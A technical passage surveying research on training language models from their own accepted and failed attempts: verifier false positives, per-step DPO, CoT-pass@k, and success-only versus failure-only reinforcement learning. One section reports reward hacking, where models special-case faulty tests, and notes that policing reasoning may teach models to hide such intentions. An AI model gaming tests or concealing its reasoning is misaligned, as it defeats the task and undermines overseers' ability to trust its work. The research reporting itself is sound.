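The system also can observe only how often the verifier accepts an attempt, not the true solve rate. The verifier accepts 14.5 percent of attempts when the true solve rate is 10 percent, and about 6 percent when it is 1 percent. In the second case, five out of six accepted attempts are wrong, but the acceptance rate may look like slow progress on a hard problem. An acceptance rate close to the verifier's error rate is therefore a warning sign.

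The error rate depends on the problem as well as the verifier. An answer check accepts half of all random guesses at a true-or-false question, but only one in a thousand if the answer could be any integer from 0 to 999. If the model solves 10 percent of attempts and guesses at random on the rest, false positives make up 82 percent of accepted attempts in the true-or-false case and about 0.9 percent in the integer case.

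Balancing the training data by keeping the same number of accepted attempts for every problem can also increase the share of wrong attempts. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 10 percent and the other half 80 percent, and the verifier still accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts. If the system keeps everything the verifier accepts, about 6 percent of the data is wrong. If it keeps equal numbers per problem, about 16 percent is wrong, because the hard problems now supply half the data.

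### Training on more of a model's own successes

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues studied how a model's performance changes as it trains on more of its own accepted attempts. They used two small models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. Two stronger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote similar new problems with solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the small models on 8,000 to 128,000 of them.

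Test error fell slowly as the number of problems $D$ grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Doubling the number of problems removed about 10 percent of the errors on GSM8K and 3 percent on MATH.

The researchers then had the fine-tuned DeepSeek model write its own solutions. It made 100 attempts at each problem, and they kept up to four varied solutions with the right final answer. Fine-tuning the original pretrained model on these worked as well as doubling the data from GPT-4 and Gemini. Having several solutions per problem only partly explains this, because even one self-written solution per problem gave better results than one from the stronger models.

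This is surprising, since one would expect the stronger models to write better solutions. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model learns solutions in its own style more easily. The pretrained model already assigned a higher probability to the self-written solutions than to those from GPT-4 and Gemini, so it could probably learn them with less memorisation.

Setlur and colleagues fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of self-written solutions from 10,000 to 128,000. Beyond a certain point, the extra solutions stopped helping, and on GSM8K they increased the error. This had not happened when the team added new problems along with new solutions.

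The researchers blame spurious steps, meaning irrelevant or incorrect steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. A model that trains on Betty's $200 learns to write such a line and to continue from it as if it led to the correct steps that follow. Imitation learning researchers call this causal confusion. The habit is harmless on problems where the model recovers, but it can lead to a wrong answer on a new problem.

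To test this explanation, the researchers added spurious steps to the training data. For each problem, they took steps the fine-tuned model had written and had it complete the solution several times from each one. They picked steps that usually led to a wrong answer and inserted them into correct solutions. Every altered solution still ended with the right answer, so an answer check would have accepted all of them. A model trained on this data did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied the steps, and in the examples the researchers looked at, it often produced more spurious steps.

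The test shows that spurious steps can do serious damage even when every final answer is right. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original plateau, because the researchers inserted many more of them than would occur naturally. The 128,000 solutions averaged 16 for each of the 8,000 problems, so the later ones may have added little new information.

The results on the two datasets also don't quite fit the formula. At a fixed verifier error rate, MATH should produce more false positives than GSM8K because the models solve fewer of its problems, but extra solutions made performance worse on GSM8K instead. The error rate may differ between the two datasets, or some other form of overfitting may be involved.

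### Which step deserves the credit

An answer check gives one verdict on a whole solution. To find spurious steps, Setlur and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the model's chance of success. They stopped a solution partway, had the model finish it several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the advantage of that step is

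$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

This is the advantage from reinforcement learning applied to one step, with the chance of success before the step as the baseline.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the idea with the problem of finding the price of one apple when four apples and three pears cost $25, and seven apples and six pears cost $49. The model begins by writing $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$. A good next step is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives $x = 1$. The model could also add the equations to get $11x + 9y = 74$, which is true but doesn't help.

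The researchers describe the advantages only as low, midrange or high, so the percentages here are invented to show the calculation:

| Solution so far | Next step | Chance of success before and after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equations | Add them | 40% → 15% | −0.25 |
| Two equations | Plan to double the first and subtract the second | 40% → 50% | +0.10 |
| Two equations and the plan | Subtract correctly | 50% → 95% | +0.45 |
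| Two equations and the plan | Make a mistake | 50% → 5% | −0.45 |

The correct subtraction is what Setlur and colleagues call a critical step, because the model's success depends on getting it right. Adding the equations has a negative advantage, although the algebra is sound, because step-level credit measures whether a step helps this particular model reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. For a stronger model that could easily recover after adding the equations, the same step would have an advantage close to zero.

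### Learning from the step where a failure went wrong

Setlur and colleagues used these estimates to train on failures. For each problem, they collected eight failed attempts and estimated the chance of success after every step. They cut each attempt off at the first step with the lowest estimate, then paired the fragment with a correct solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs raised the probability of the correct solution relative to the fragment. The researchers call the method per-step DPO and credit an earlier method, Self-Explore, for the practical scheme.

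Per-step DPO matched ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as much data from the stronger models, while training on the model's own successes matched fine-tuning on twice as much. It improved both small models on both datasets. Pass@5 also improved, so the gain did not come only from giving the same answers more consistently. Per-step DPO also raised accuracy by more than 6 percent in the model that had learned the inserted spurious steps.

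The factor of eight refers only to the number of training problems, not to the computation needed to estimate the advantages. The researchers scored each step by whether at least one of five completions would succeed. For example, a problem with eight failed attempts of eight steps each needs 64 such estimates, or at least 320 completions. The method is therefore most attractive when good problems are scarcer than computing power.

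Two further experiments help separate the benefit of using failures from the benefit of judging individual steps. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on steps with high advantages, taken from both successful and failed attempts. This also removed the plateau, even though it is a form of imitation and penalises nothing. In the second, they applied per-step DPO to successful attempts as well, treating the first step with a low chance of success as probably spurious. On MATH, this lowered the error further at every data size. So much of the benefit seems to come from identifying which steps to learn from, and successes contain steps worth penalising.

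The theory behind the method assumes pairs that begin with the same steps and differ only in the next one. If the sampling favours steps with higher advantages in the right proportion, Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy under DPO is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{step}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{step}) \times e^{A/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move from the old one. With $\tau = 0.25$ and the invented numbers above, adding the equations gets a factor of 0.37 and planning to subtract gets 1.49, so planning becomes about four times as likely relative to adding. The method they used in most experiments only approximates this, because the correct solution in a pair generally doesn't begin with the same steps as the failed one.

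### Why random pairs did not help

Setlur and colleagues also tried standard DPO, which pairs a complete correct solution with a complete failed one. On MATH, it did no better than fine-tuning on the stronger models' solutions, and adding more problems made it worse. Adjusting the strength of the DPO penalty didn't fully prevent the decline. Choosing pairs that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but per-step DPO was still better.

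Standard DPO treats each attempt as a whole, so it makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and spurious steps in successful attempts more likely. The researchers measured the average chance of success after each step and found that standard DPO did not improve this chance at the early steps, where the model most needed help.

Comparing whole attempts can work, since GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same reward and it improves reasoning models. A likely reason for the difference from standard DPO is that GRPO keeps drawing new attempts from the updated model. A sound step that appears in both successes and failures is rewarded in some attempts and penalized in others, and these effects partly cancel out over many attempts. Standard DPO in this study used a fixed set of pairs, so new attempts could not correct accidental associations in those pairs.

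### When the estimates mislead

Step-level credit depends on the model's own ability to finish the solution, so it can reward a spurious step. If the model has memorised such a step so thoroughly that it still gets the right answer on most training problems, the step's estimated advantage will be high. Training will then make the step more likely, and the next estimate may be higher still.

Setlur and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simple task. A star-shaped graph has several paths from its centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end point. The only hard choice is the first node after the centre, because the model can copy the rest from the graph. Fine-tuning on correct paths taught the model to memorise that first node in the training examples, which didn't help it on new graphs.

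Switching to per-step DPO after 60 or 200 rounds of ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced the error on new graphs. Switching after 580 rounds did not improve on continued fine-tuning. By then, the memorised choice usually led to success on the training graphs, so its estimated value was high and the method did not treat the critical step differently from the others. If the same holds for larger models, failures are most useful before a model has formed a fixed habit from long training on successes. But the graph task is much simpler than ordinary mathematics, so the timing may not carry over.

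Scoring a step by the best of five completions makes the estimates less noisy when most steps have a fair chance of success, but it also overrates weak steps, and with enough completions almost every step gets a good score. If the model succeeds from a step 5 percent of the time, it has a 23 percent chance of at least one success in five completions and a 92 percent chance in 50.

### Does rewarding answers improve reasoning?

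False positives do not necessarily make a model's reasoning worse overall. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers usually improves the reasoning too, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

Let $s$ now be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of sound and flawed attempts that the verifier accepts. The average reward is $\mu = st + (1-s)f$. If the group is large and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

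$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(t-f)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{s(t-f)}{\sigma}.$$

As long as $t$ is greater than $f$, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and flawed attempts a negative one.

With a solve rate of 10 percent and a verifier that accepts every sound attempt and 5 percent of flawed ones, the averages are about +2.43 for sound attempts and −0.27 for flawed ones. A flawed attempt that passes also gets +2.43, but the 95 percent that fail get −0.41 each, which makes the average for flawed attempts negative. Fine-tuning at length on a fixed set of accepted attempts has no negative values to offset the flawed attempts that pass. In this example, 31 percent of that set is wrong, and training makes all of it more likely.

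The proof requires $t > f$, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold. If a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers, training can reinforce the bias. A more general weakness is that the proof puts all flawed reasoning into one group. Suppose one shortcut reaches the right answer 30 percent of the time on a problem where the average acceptance rate is 14.5 percent. Its average advantage is about +0.44, so GRPO makes it more common, even though flawed reasoning as a whole has a negative advantage. GRPO starts to make the shortcut less common only when the average acceptance rate rises above 30 percent.

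Wen and colleagues use nearly the same argument to explain why responses grow longer during training. If long attempts are right more often than short ones, training favours long attempts, even on easy problems that don't need them. The same reasoning applies to any trait that is more common in accepted attempts than in rejected ones, so the theorem explains why training can both improve reasoning and reinforce successful shortcuts.

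### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-pass@k to measure the effect. This metric is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Ordinary pass@k can be misleading when $k$ is large, because a model can guess the right answer by chance. For example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use as a test, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. For a given problem, 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 percent chance of including the right answer.

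The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B on ordinary pass@k as $k$ grew, and sometimes passed it. Other researchers had interpreted similar results as a sign that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often. But when measured by CoT-pass@k, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the stronger evidence because they were released after Qwen2.5-32B's training data cutoff.

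The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, Math-500 and AMC23, where the pretrained model could already solve the problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers in varied formats. Wen and colleagues think this is because it was trained only on mathematics problems with integer answers.

These findings depend on grades from another language model, with eight billion parameters, which can also make mistakes. It graded each chain of thought several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, counting the reasoning as correct if any, most or all of the grades were positive. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule. But reasoning counted as correct only if it was complete as well as accurate, so a short solution that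 skipped steps could fail without containing an error. This might favour the trained model if it writes out more of its work.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see how reasoning changed during it. Their run reached about 44 percent on AIME 2024, below the 50 percent that the method's developers had reported. The share of right answers with correct reasoning (one minus the share of false positives) rose from the beginning of training, and CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. On the harder training problems, however, the number of right answers grew faster than the share with correct reasoning.

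After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Suppose the verifier accepts 98 percent of attempts and a fifth of those are flawed. It must then be accepting at least about 91 percent of all flawed attempts. This error rate has become very high on these problems because training favoured the flawed attempts that could pass the verifier, even though the verifier itself did not change.

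This runs against Wen and colleagues' expectation, stated in their discussion of the theorem, that flawed reasoning would reach right answers less often as training went on. Once almost every attempt passes, the difference between $t$ and $f$ is close to zero, so training puts almost no pressure on the reasoning to improve. Checking answers can therefore improve reasoning early in training but stop helping while many flaws remain.

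### Acceptable outcomes with suspect reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Removing every attempt that contains a hack from the training data may not prevent it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model hacked more after training on data filtered this way than it did before.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating the input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

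The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked in 28 percent of attempts.
2. They sampled ten attempts at a time and selected ones without hacks. Another language model checked the selection, and the researchers then searched it by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
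3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

The resulting model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Fine-tuning on the model's honest solutions with the instruction left in place lowered the hack rate, as one would expect.

The difference seems to come from the reasoning the model wrote before its code. In about half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests. It said it intended to pass them in 32 percent of the examples and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In the problem about the smallest number, it noticed the faulty test, considered adding a special case to get around it, and then wrote a correct function. Thinking about the tests is an ordinary response to the instruction, but when the instruction is removed, the model learns to think that way without being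 told to.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterward. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often hacked before, hacked less, but still more than when they trained with the instruction left in. The honest final answers in the examples probably lower the hack rate, while the reasoning about the tests raises it. A model that already reasons about the tests a lot would have less to learn from that reasoning.

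The results on other models also help to rule out subliminal learning as the only explanation. In subliminal learning, which can sometimes occur in language models, a model passes on a trait through outputs that show no sign of it. The researchers expected a purely subliminal effect to disappear when the examples came from a different model, but the effect persisted. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

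STaR's hints create a similar mismatch. The model writes a rationale with the correct answer in its prompt, then trains on that rationale with the answer removed from the prompt. The verifier checks that the rationale reaches the correct answer, but not that the model could have produced it without the hint. In both cases, the accepted attempts come from a different prompt than the one used in training, and they can carry over habits that only made sense under the original prompt.

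One reader of the post suggested that the selection could favour suspicious reasoning, since the examples kept might come disproportionately from problems where the model thinks about hacking but has no easy way to do it. Sampling ten attempts at a time reduces this problem, because it often yields an honest solution even where hacking is easy. Another reader objected to the comparison behind the post's claim that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary training had kept the instruction in the prompt, which may have taught the model to hack only when told to.

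The most useful missing test would be to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If the increase in hacking vanished, the reasoning would be the cause. One of the researchers agreed that this test would be valuable, as would one that rewrites the reasoning. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

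Keeping the original instruction in the training prompt avoids the mismatch without judging the model's reasoning, and it worked in this experiment. Another option is to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome and reject attempts that consider a hack, but this may teach the model to leave those thoughts out while behaving the same way. One of the researchers mentioned this option and noted that people who work on the problem consider it a "forbidden technique".

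### When the verifier rewards a hack

If the verifier accepts hacks, training favors them more directly. Under GRPO, a hack that passes more often than the average attempt has a positive average advantage, so it becomes more common for the same reason that a successful shortcut does. Penalizing failed attempts doesn't prevent this if the hack rarely fails.

Some alignment researchers suspect that rewarding a hack on one task could make a model more likely to hack on others. The reward may reinforce kinds of reasoning that are useful for hacking in many settings, such as working out how an evaluator will score an answer. In the extreme case, the model would act dishonestly or harmfully whenever it expected doing so to raise its score.

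*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* supports one part of this idea, since training on reasoning about the tests increased hacking even without any successful hacks in the data. It does not show that the behaviour spreads to other settings, because the researchers tested the model on the same kind of problem they trained it on.

A model might hack less after an intervention simply because it learned less from training. *Steering RL Training* therefore compares interventions in an environment that has a loophole with ordinary reinforcement learning in one that does not. An intervention counts as successful only if the model hacks no more than it would have without the loophole and performs at least as well on the task.

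## Experiments that train on successes, on failures, or on both

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses successes and failures together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. To separate their effects, researchers have trained copies of one model on only successes or only failures. Both kinds of training have the same average update on fresh attempts, so any difference between the copies must come from small samples, reused batches, clipping or another detail of the setup. Two research teams made this comparison in 2025 and reached different conclusions about how much a model can learn from failures alone.

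### Five ways of training one model

Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The copies trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts at each problem. One copy learned only from correct attempts, which each received +1, and another learned only from incorrect attempts, which each received −1. Two more learned from both kinds, one through proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the other through GRPO. The last also learned from both, through Weighted-REINFORCE, a method Zhu and colleagues propose. It modifies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, by multiplying the reward for a success by 0.1 while leaving the penalty for a failure at full strength.

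The researchers then sampled 256 attempts at every test problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256, for MATH and the 2025 AIME competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
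| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one attempt per MATH problem, training on failures alone raised accuracy by 12.5 points and training on successes alone raised it by 10.9. With 256 attempts, the failure-only model matched the untrained one, while the success-only model fell 5.7 points below it. The success-only model was already behind at four attempts, solving 81.6 percent of problems compared with the untrained model's 83.7 percent.

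The AIME figures are much noisier. The 2025 competition has 30 problems, so the gap between 43.3 and 53.3 percent is three problems. Success-only training gave the best pass@1 on AIME 2025 and on AMC23, another small competition set. Zhu and colleagues report no error ranges, so the MATH results are more reliable evidence.

Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern as pass@256. It fell quickly under success-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level under failure-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. The success-only model improved fastest at first, then levelled off while the others overtook it.

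The contrast was sharper on a second model, Qwen3-4B. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. They knew the model could do better than it did in non-thinking mode, because in thinking mode it solved 94.5 percent of MATH on one attempt. Failure-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0 percent and GRPO brought it to 93.9. Success-only training produced no improvement and significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to success-only training reinforcing whatever the model already does most often, which here was the weaker way of answering.

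These one-sided conditions differ from the two halves of GRPO, which makes no update when all eight attempts at a problem have the same outcome. The success-only condition had no baseline, so it kept reinforcing all eight attempts at problems the model had already mastered, and the failure-only condition kept penalising all eight attempts at problems the model never solved. With a success rate around 70 percent, the success-only model also trained on more than twice as many attempts per batch as the failure-only model. Some of its lost variety may come from this extra training on easy problems. A success-only run that skipped mastered problems would help test this.

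### What a penalty does to the next token

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by working out how one update changes the model's choice of the next token. Suppose the model drew token $y$, with probability $\pi_y$, in a failed attempt. In their analysis, the update changes the logits by amounts proportional to

$$\text{token } y:\; -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \text{any other token } v:\; +\pi_v\,\pi_y.$$

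For a successful attempt, the signs reverse. As with outputs A, B and C earlier, reinforcing one choice lowers the logits of correct alternatives, while penalising a wrong choice raises them, with the largest increases for the most likely ones.

The factor $1-\pi_y$ keeps the penalty small for tokens about which the model is nearly certain, so training on a failed solution barely affects the ordinary grammar and sound algebra in it. Failure-only training also stops changing the model once it stops failing, whereas success-only training without a baseline keeps raising the probability of correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues contrast failure-only training with an entropy bonus, a common way to preserve variety. An entropy bonus lowers the probability of any token that is much likelier than average, right or wrong, and raises the probability of implausible ones.

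However, this analysis differs from the training. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss that contains the probability of each token, whereas the usual policy-gradient rule contains its logarithm. The model already draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a loss that multiplies by the probability again counts it twice. The logarithm removes the extra factor, and the drawn token's logit falls by $1-\pi_y$.

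| Probability of the drawn token | Fall in its logit, using the probability | Fall in its logit, using the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

In the actual runs, the loss used the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. At the first step on a batch, this ratio has the same gradient as the logarithm of the token's current probability. Near-certain tokens are therefore still protected, but a rare token in a failed attempt gets almost the full penalty instead of a hundredth of it. This may help explain why penalties can destabilise training.

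The analysis also implies that how much a penalty helps depends on the model's next most likely token. If that token is also wrong, the penalty raises its probability the most. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and describe failure-only training as refining what a model already knows. Qwen3-4B is an almost ideal case for it because the model could already answer in the better way before training.

### Where one-sided training broke down

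Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the comparison on three models and found failure-only training much less reliable. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B again, along with the general pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. To train on both successes and failures, they used DAPO, the GRPO variant that keeps only groups with mixed outcomes.

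| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward drops, then recovers as the model learns to guess | Reward fluctuates and the text becomes garbled | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

Trained on successes alone, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote shorter and shorter responses until it gave only a final answer with no working. An answer check accepts a correct guess, so the reward did not discourage this. Trained on failures alone, the model wrote longer responses and drifted into improbable text, some of it nonsense. Tang and colleagues explain that each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, some of it to irrelevant ones. Without successes, nothing in the training moves the model back toward text that leads to correct answers.

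The distilled model got worse under either kind of training, and the decline grew over time. The failure-only version earned less reward on the training problems than the success-only version but scored higher on the validation problems, so what it learned generalized better.

Tang and colleagues conclude that failure-only training succeeds only on certain models. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model that both they and Zhu and colleagues tested, the two teams' results are fairly close, and they differ more over whether to call those results a success. Tang and colleagues found that failure-only training matched DAPO at pass@32. Zhu and colleagues report AIME 2025 scores at 32 attempts of 34.6 percent for failure-only training and 32.8 percent for GRPO.

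Training length probably matters too. Zhu and colleagues report as a limitation that performance declined noticeably when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of gradient steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not decline this way. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32, for 16 updates per batch and up to 4,800 in total. Zhu and colleagues made about four updates per batch. Tang and colleagues therefore trained well past the point where Zhu and colleagues saw a decline, and made more of their updates on attempts from an outdated policy.

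### Sharpening and discovery

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent (sharpening) or also produces new ones (discovery). Tang and colleagues measured both by splitting attempts into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. They measured sharpening as the share of an attempt's n-grams that had appeared in earlier correct attempts, and discovery as the share that had never appeared before. Success-only training scored highest on sharpening and lowest on discovery, failure-only training did the reverse, and DAPO came between them on both.

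The discovery score is easy to misread, because a new string of tokens isn't necessarily a new idea. Garbled text consists almost entirely of n-grams that the model has never written before, so Qwen3-8B-Base could score well even as its reasoning became incoherent. The score also tends to fall during training, whatever the model does, because the number of n-grams already seen keeps growing.

Another of the team's experiments says more about where variety comes from. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they changed the weight of particular tokens within an attempt, choosing the fifth of tokens with the highest or lowest probability. Increasing the weight had these effects on entropy:

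| Tokens that count for more | In successful attempts | In failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely ones | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely ones | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcing a success narrows the policy when the success consists of text the model was already likely to write, as most successes do. Penalising an unlikely token also narrows the policy, because most of the freed probability goes to the tokens that were already most likely.

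Tang and colleagues turned this into a training method called A3PO, which starts by doubling the weight of the least likely 20 percent of tokens in successes and the most likely 20 percent in failures. The extra weight then shrinks by 0.005 per step and disappears after 200 steps, because leaving it in place made training unstable. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics tests, one science test and one programming test.

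| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

Both parts of the method seem to help. On the three mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2 percent with A3PO, 50.8 without the change to successes, 50.8 without the change to failures, and 48.3 without either. The scores are probably somewhat too high in absolute terms, because Tang and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported the version that averaged best on those same five tests.

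### Variety lost on unsolved problems

GRPO and PPO also lost variety in Zhu and colleagues' runs, although they use failures. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) studied how this loss develops during training in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO and kept count of how many training problems each had solved at least once. They then drew the same number of attempts from the models as they were before GRPO training.

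With the same number of attempts, the models in training at first solved more of the training problems than the untrained models, but eventually the untrained models had solved more. The models in training had also produced fewer distinct answers, including on problems they had never solved.

GRPO gets no signal from the reward on a problem that the model has never solved, so the loss of diversity there must come from training on other problems. As the model concentrates on a few successful answers to the problems it can solve, the shared weights make its answers to unsolved problems less varied too. Song and colleagues call this a transfer of diversity degradation. Learning from successes on easy problems can therefore reduce the chance of a first success on a hard one.

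Song and colleagues tried several remedies that use only the final answer. One adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an answer that the model has already given $N$ times, so rare answers earn more. This helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve their results on test problems. Results were better when the researchers subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that.

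Another remedy penalises an answer according to how many other attempts in the same batch share it. On unsolved problems, this raised the number of distinct answers in eight attempts from 4.8 under GRPO to 5.4, and it gave the best pass@k for large $k$ at the end of training. A seemingly similar bonus for unique answers brought no meaningful improvement. Much as in the success-only and failure-only runs, penalising what the model does too often preserved more variety than rewarding something else. This time the pattern held for a Llama model as well as a Qwen model.

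### One tenth or one half?

Zhu and colleagues recommend giving successes a tenth of the weight of failures. Tang and colleagues scaled the advantages of successes or failures by factors from 0.2 to 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when successes had half the weight of failures. They found that the ratio of the two weights mattered more than their absolute sizes. For example, doubling the weight of successes had much the same effect as halving the weight of failures.

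The two numbers look further apart than they are, because they multiply different things. Weighted-REINFORCE as Zhu and colleagues define it has no baseline, so its balance depends on how often the model succeeds. If a share $p$ of attempts succeed and each success has weight $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{\text{total weight of successes}}{\text{total weight of failures}} = \frac{\lambda p}{1-p}.$$

When a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO and DAPO already give the two sets advantages of equal total magnitude. Halving the advantages of successes therefore makes the ratio of the success total to the failure total 0.5 at any success rate.

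| Success rate | Ratio with successes weighted at 0.1 and no baseline | Ratio with success advantages halved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 83% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 percent of the MATH test problems on one attempt before training and about 77 percent after Weighted-REINFORCE. At those rates, the ratio of total weight on successes to total weight on failures would rise from about 0.17 to 0.33, not far below the one half in Tang and colleagues' setting. But the recommendations conflict on hard problems. For a problem with two successes in eight attempts, Tang and colleagues' setting gives each success an advantage of +0.87 and each failure −0.58, so a success still counts for more than a failure. Weighted-REINFORCE gives them +0.1 and −1, so a failure counts for more.

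The teams also had different data and different goals. Tang and colleagues trained on problems from DAPO's dataset. Song and colleagues class that dataset as medium in difficulty and MATH as easy. Harder data contains more failures, so penalties would make up more of the update under a rule without a baseline, and some extra weight on successes would help to stabilise training. Zhu and colleagues wanted good results at every $k$ up to 256, which favours methods that preserve variety, while Tang and colleagues put more emphasis on average accuracy.

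The smallest ratio Tang and colleagues tried in their scaling experiment was 0.2, and Zhu and colleagues report results only for 0.1. But Tang and colleagues also ran Weighted-REINFORCE as a comparison for A3PO, and on each of their three models it beat DAPO on average, by around one point. Both teams therefore found an improvement from giving failures somewhat more weight than standard training does. The best weight probably depends on the success rate and so changes as the model learns.

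### Ability or lucky guesses?

Much of the case against success-only training relies on pass@k at large $k$, and researchers dispute what that measures. The debate started when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained by reinforcement learning do better than the base models they started from with few attempts but worse with many. They took this to mean that the training shifts a model toward solutions it could already produce and adds no new ability.

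In one reply, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, a metric that requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. Their results suggest that some of the untrained model's successes after many attempts were lucky.

Lucky guesses could also inflate the score of failure-only training. A model that gives a wider range of wrong answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance. If it guessed evenly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers, 256 attempts would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. On 14 problems that it had no idea how to solve, it would get about three right, which is the gap between success-only and failure-only training on AIME 2025. Real guesses are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough estimate.

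Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the MATH results. The success-only model fell behind the untrained one with only four attempts, too few for guessing to help much unless there are few possible answers. MATH also has many more test problems. But Zhu and colleagues checked only final answers, so nobody knows how many of the extra successes had sound reasoning. Applying CoT-pass@k to the success-only and failure-only models would be a straightforward way to find out.

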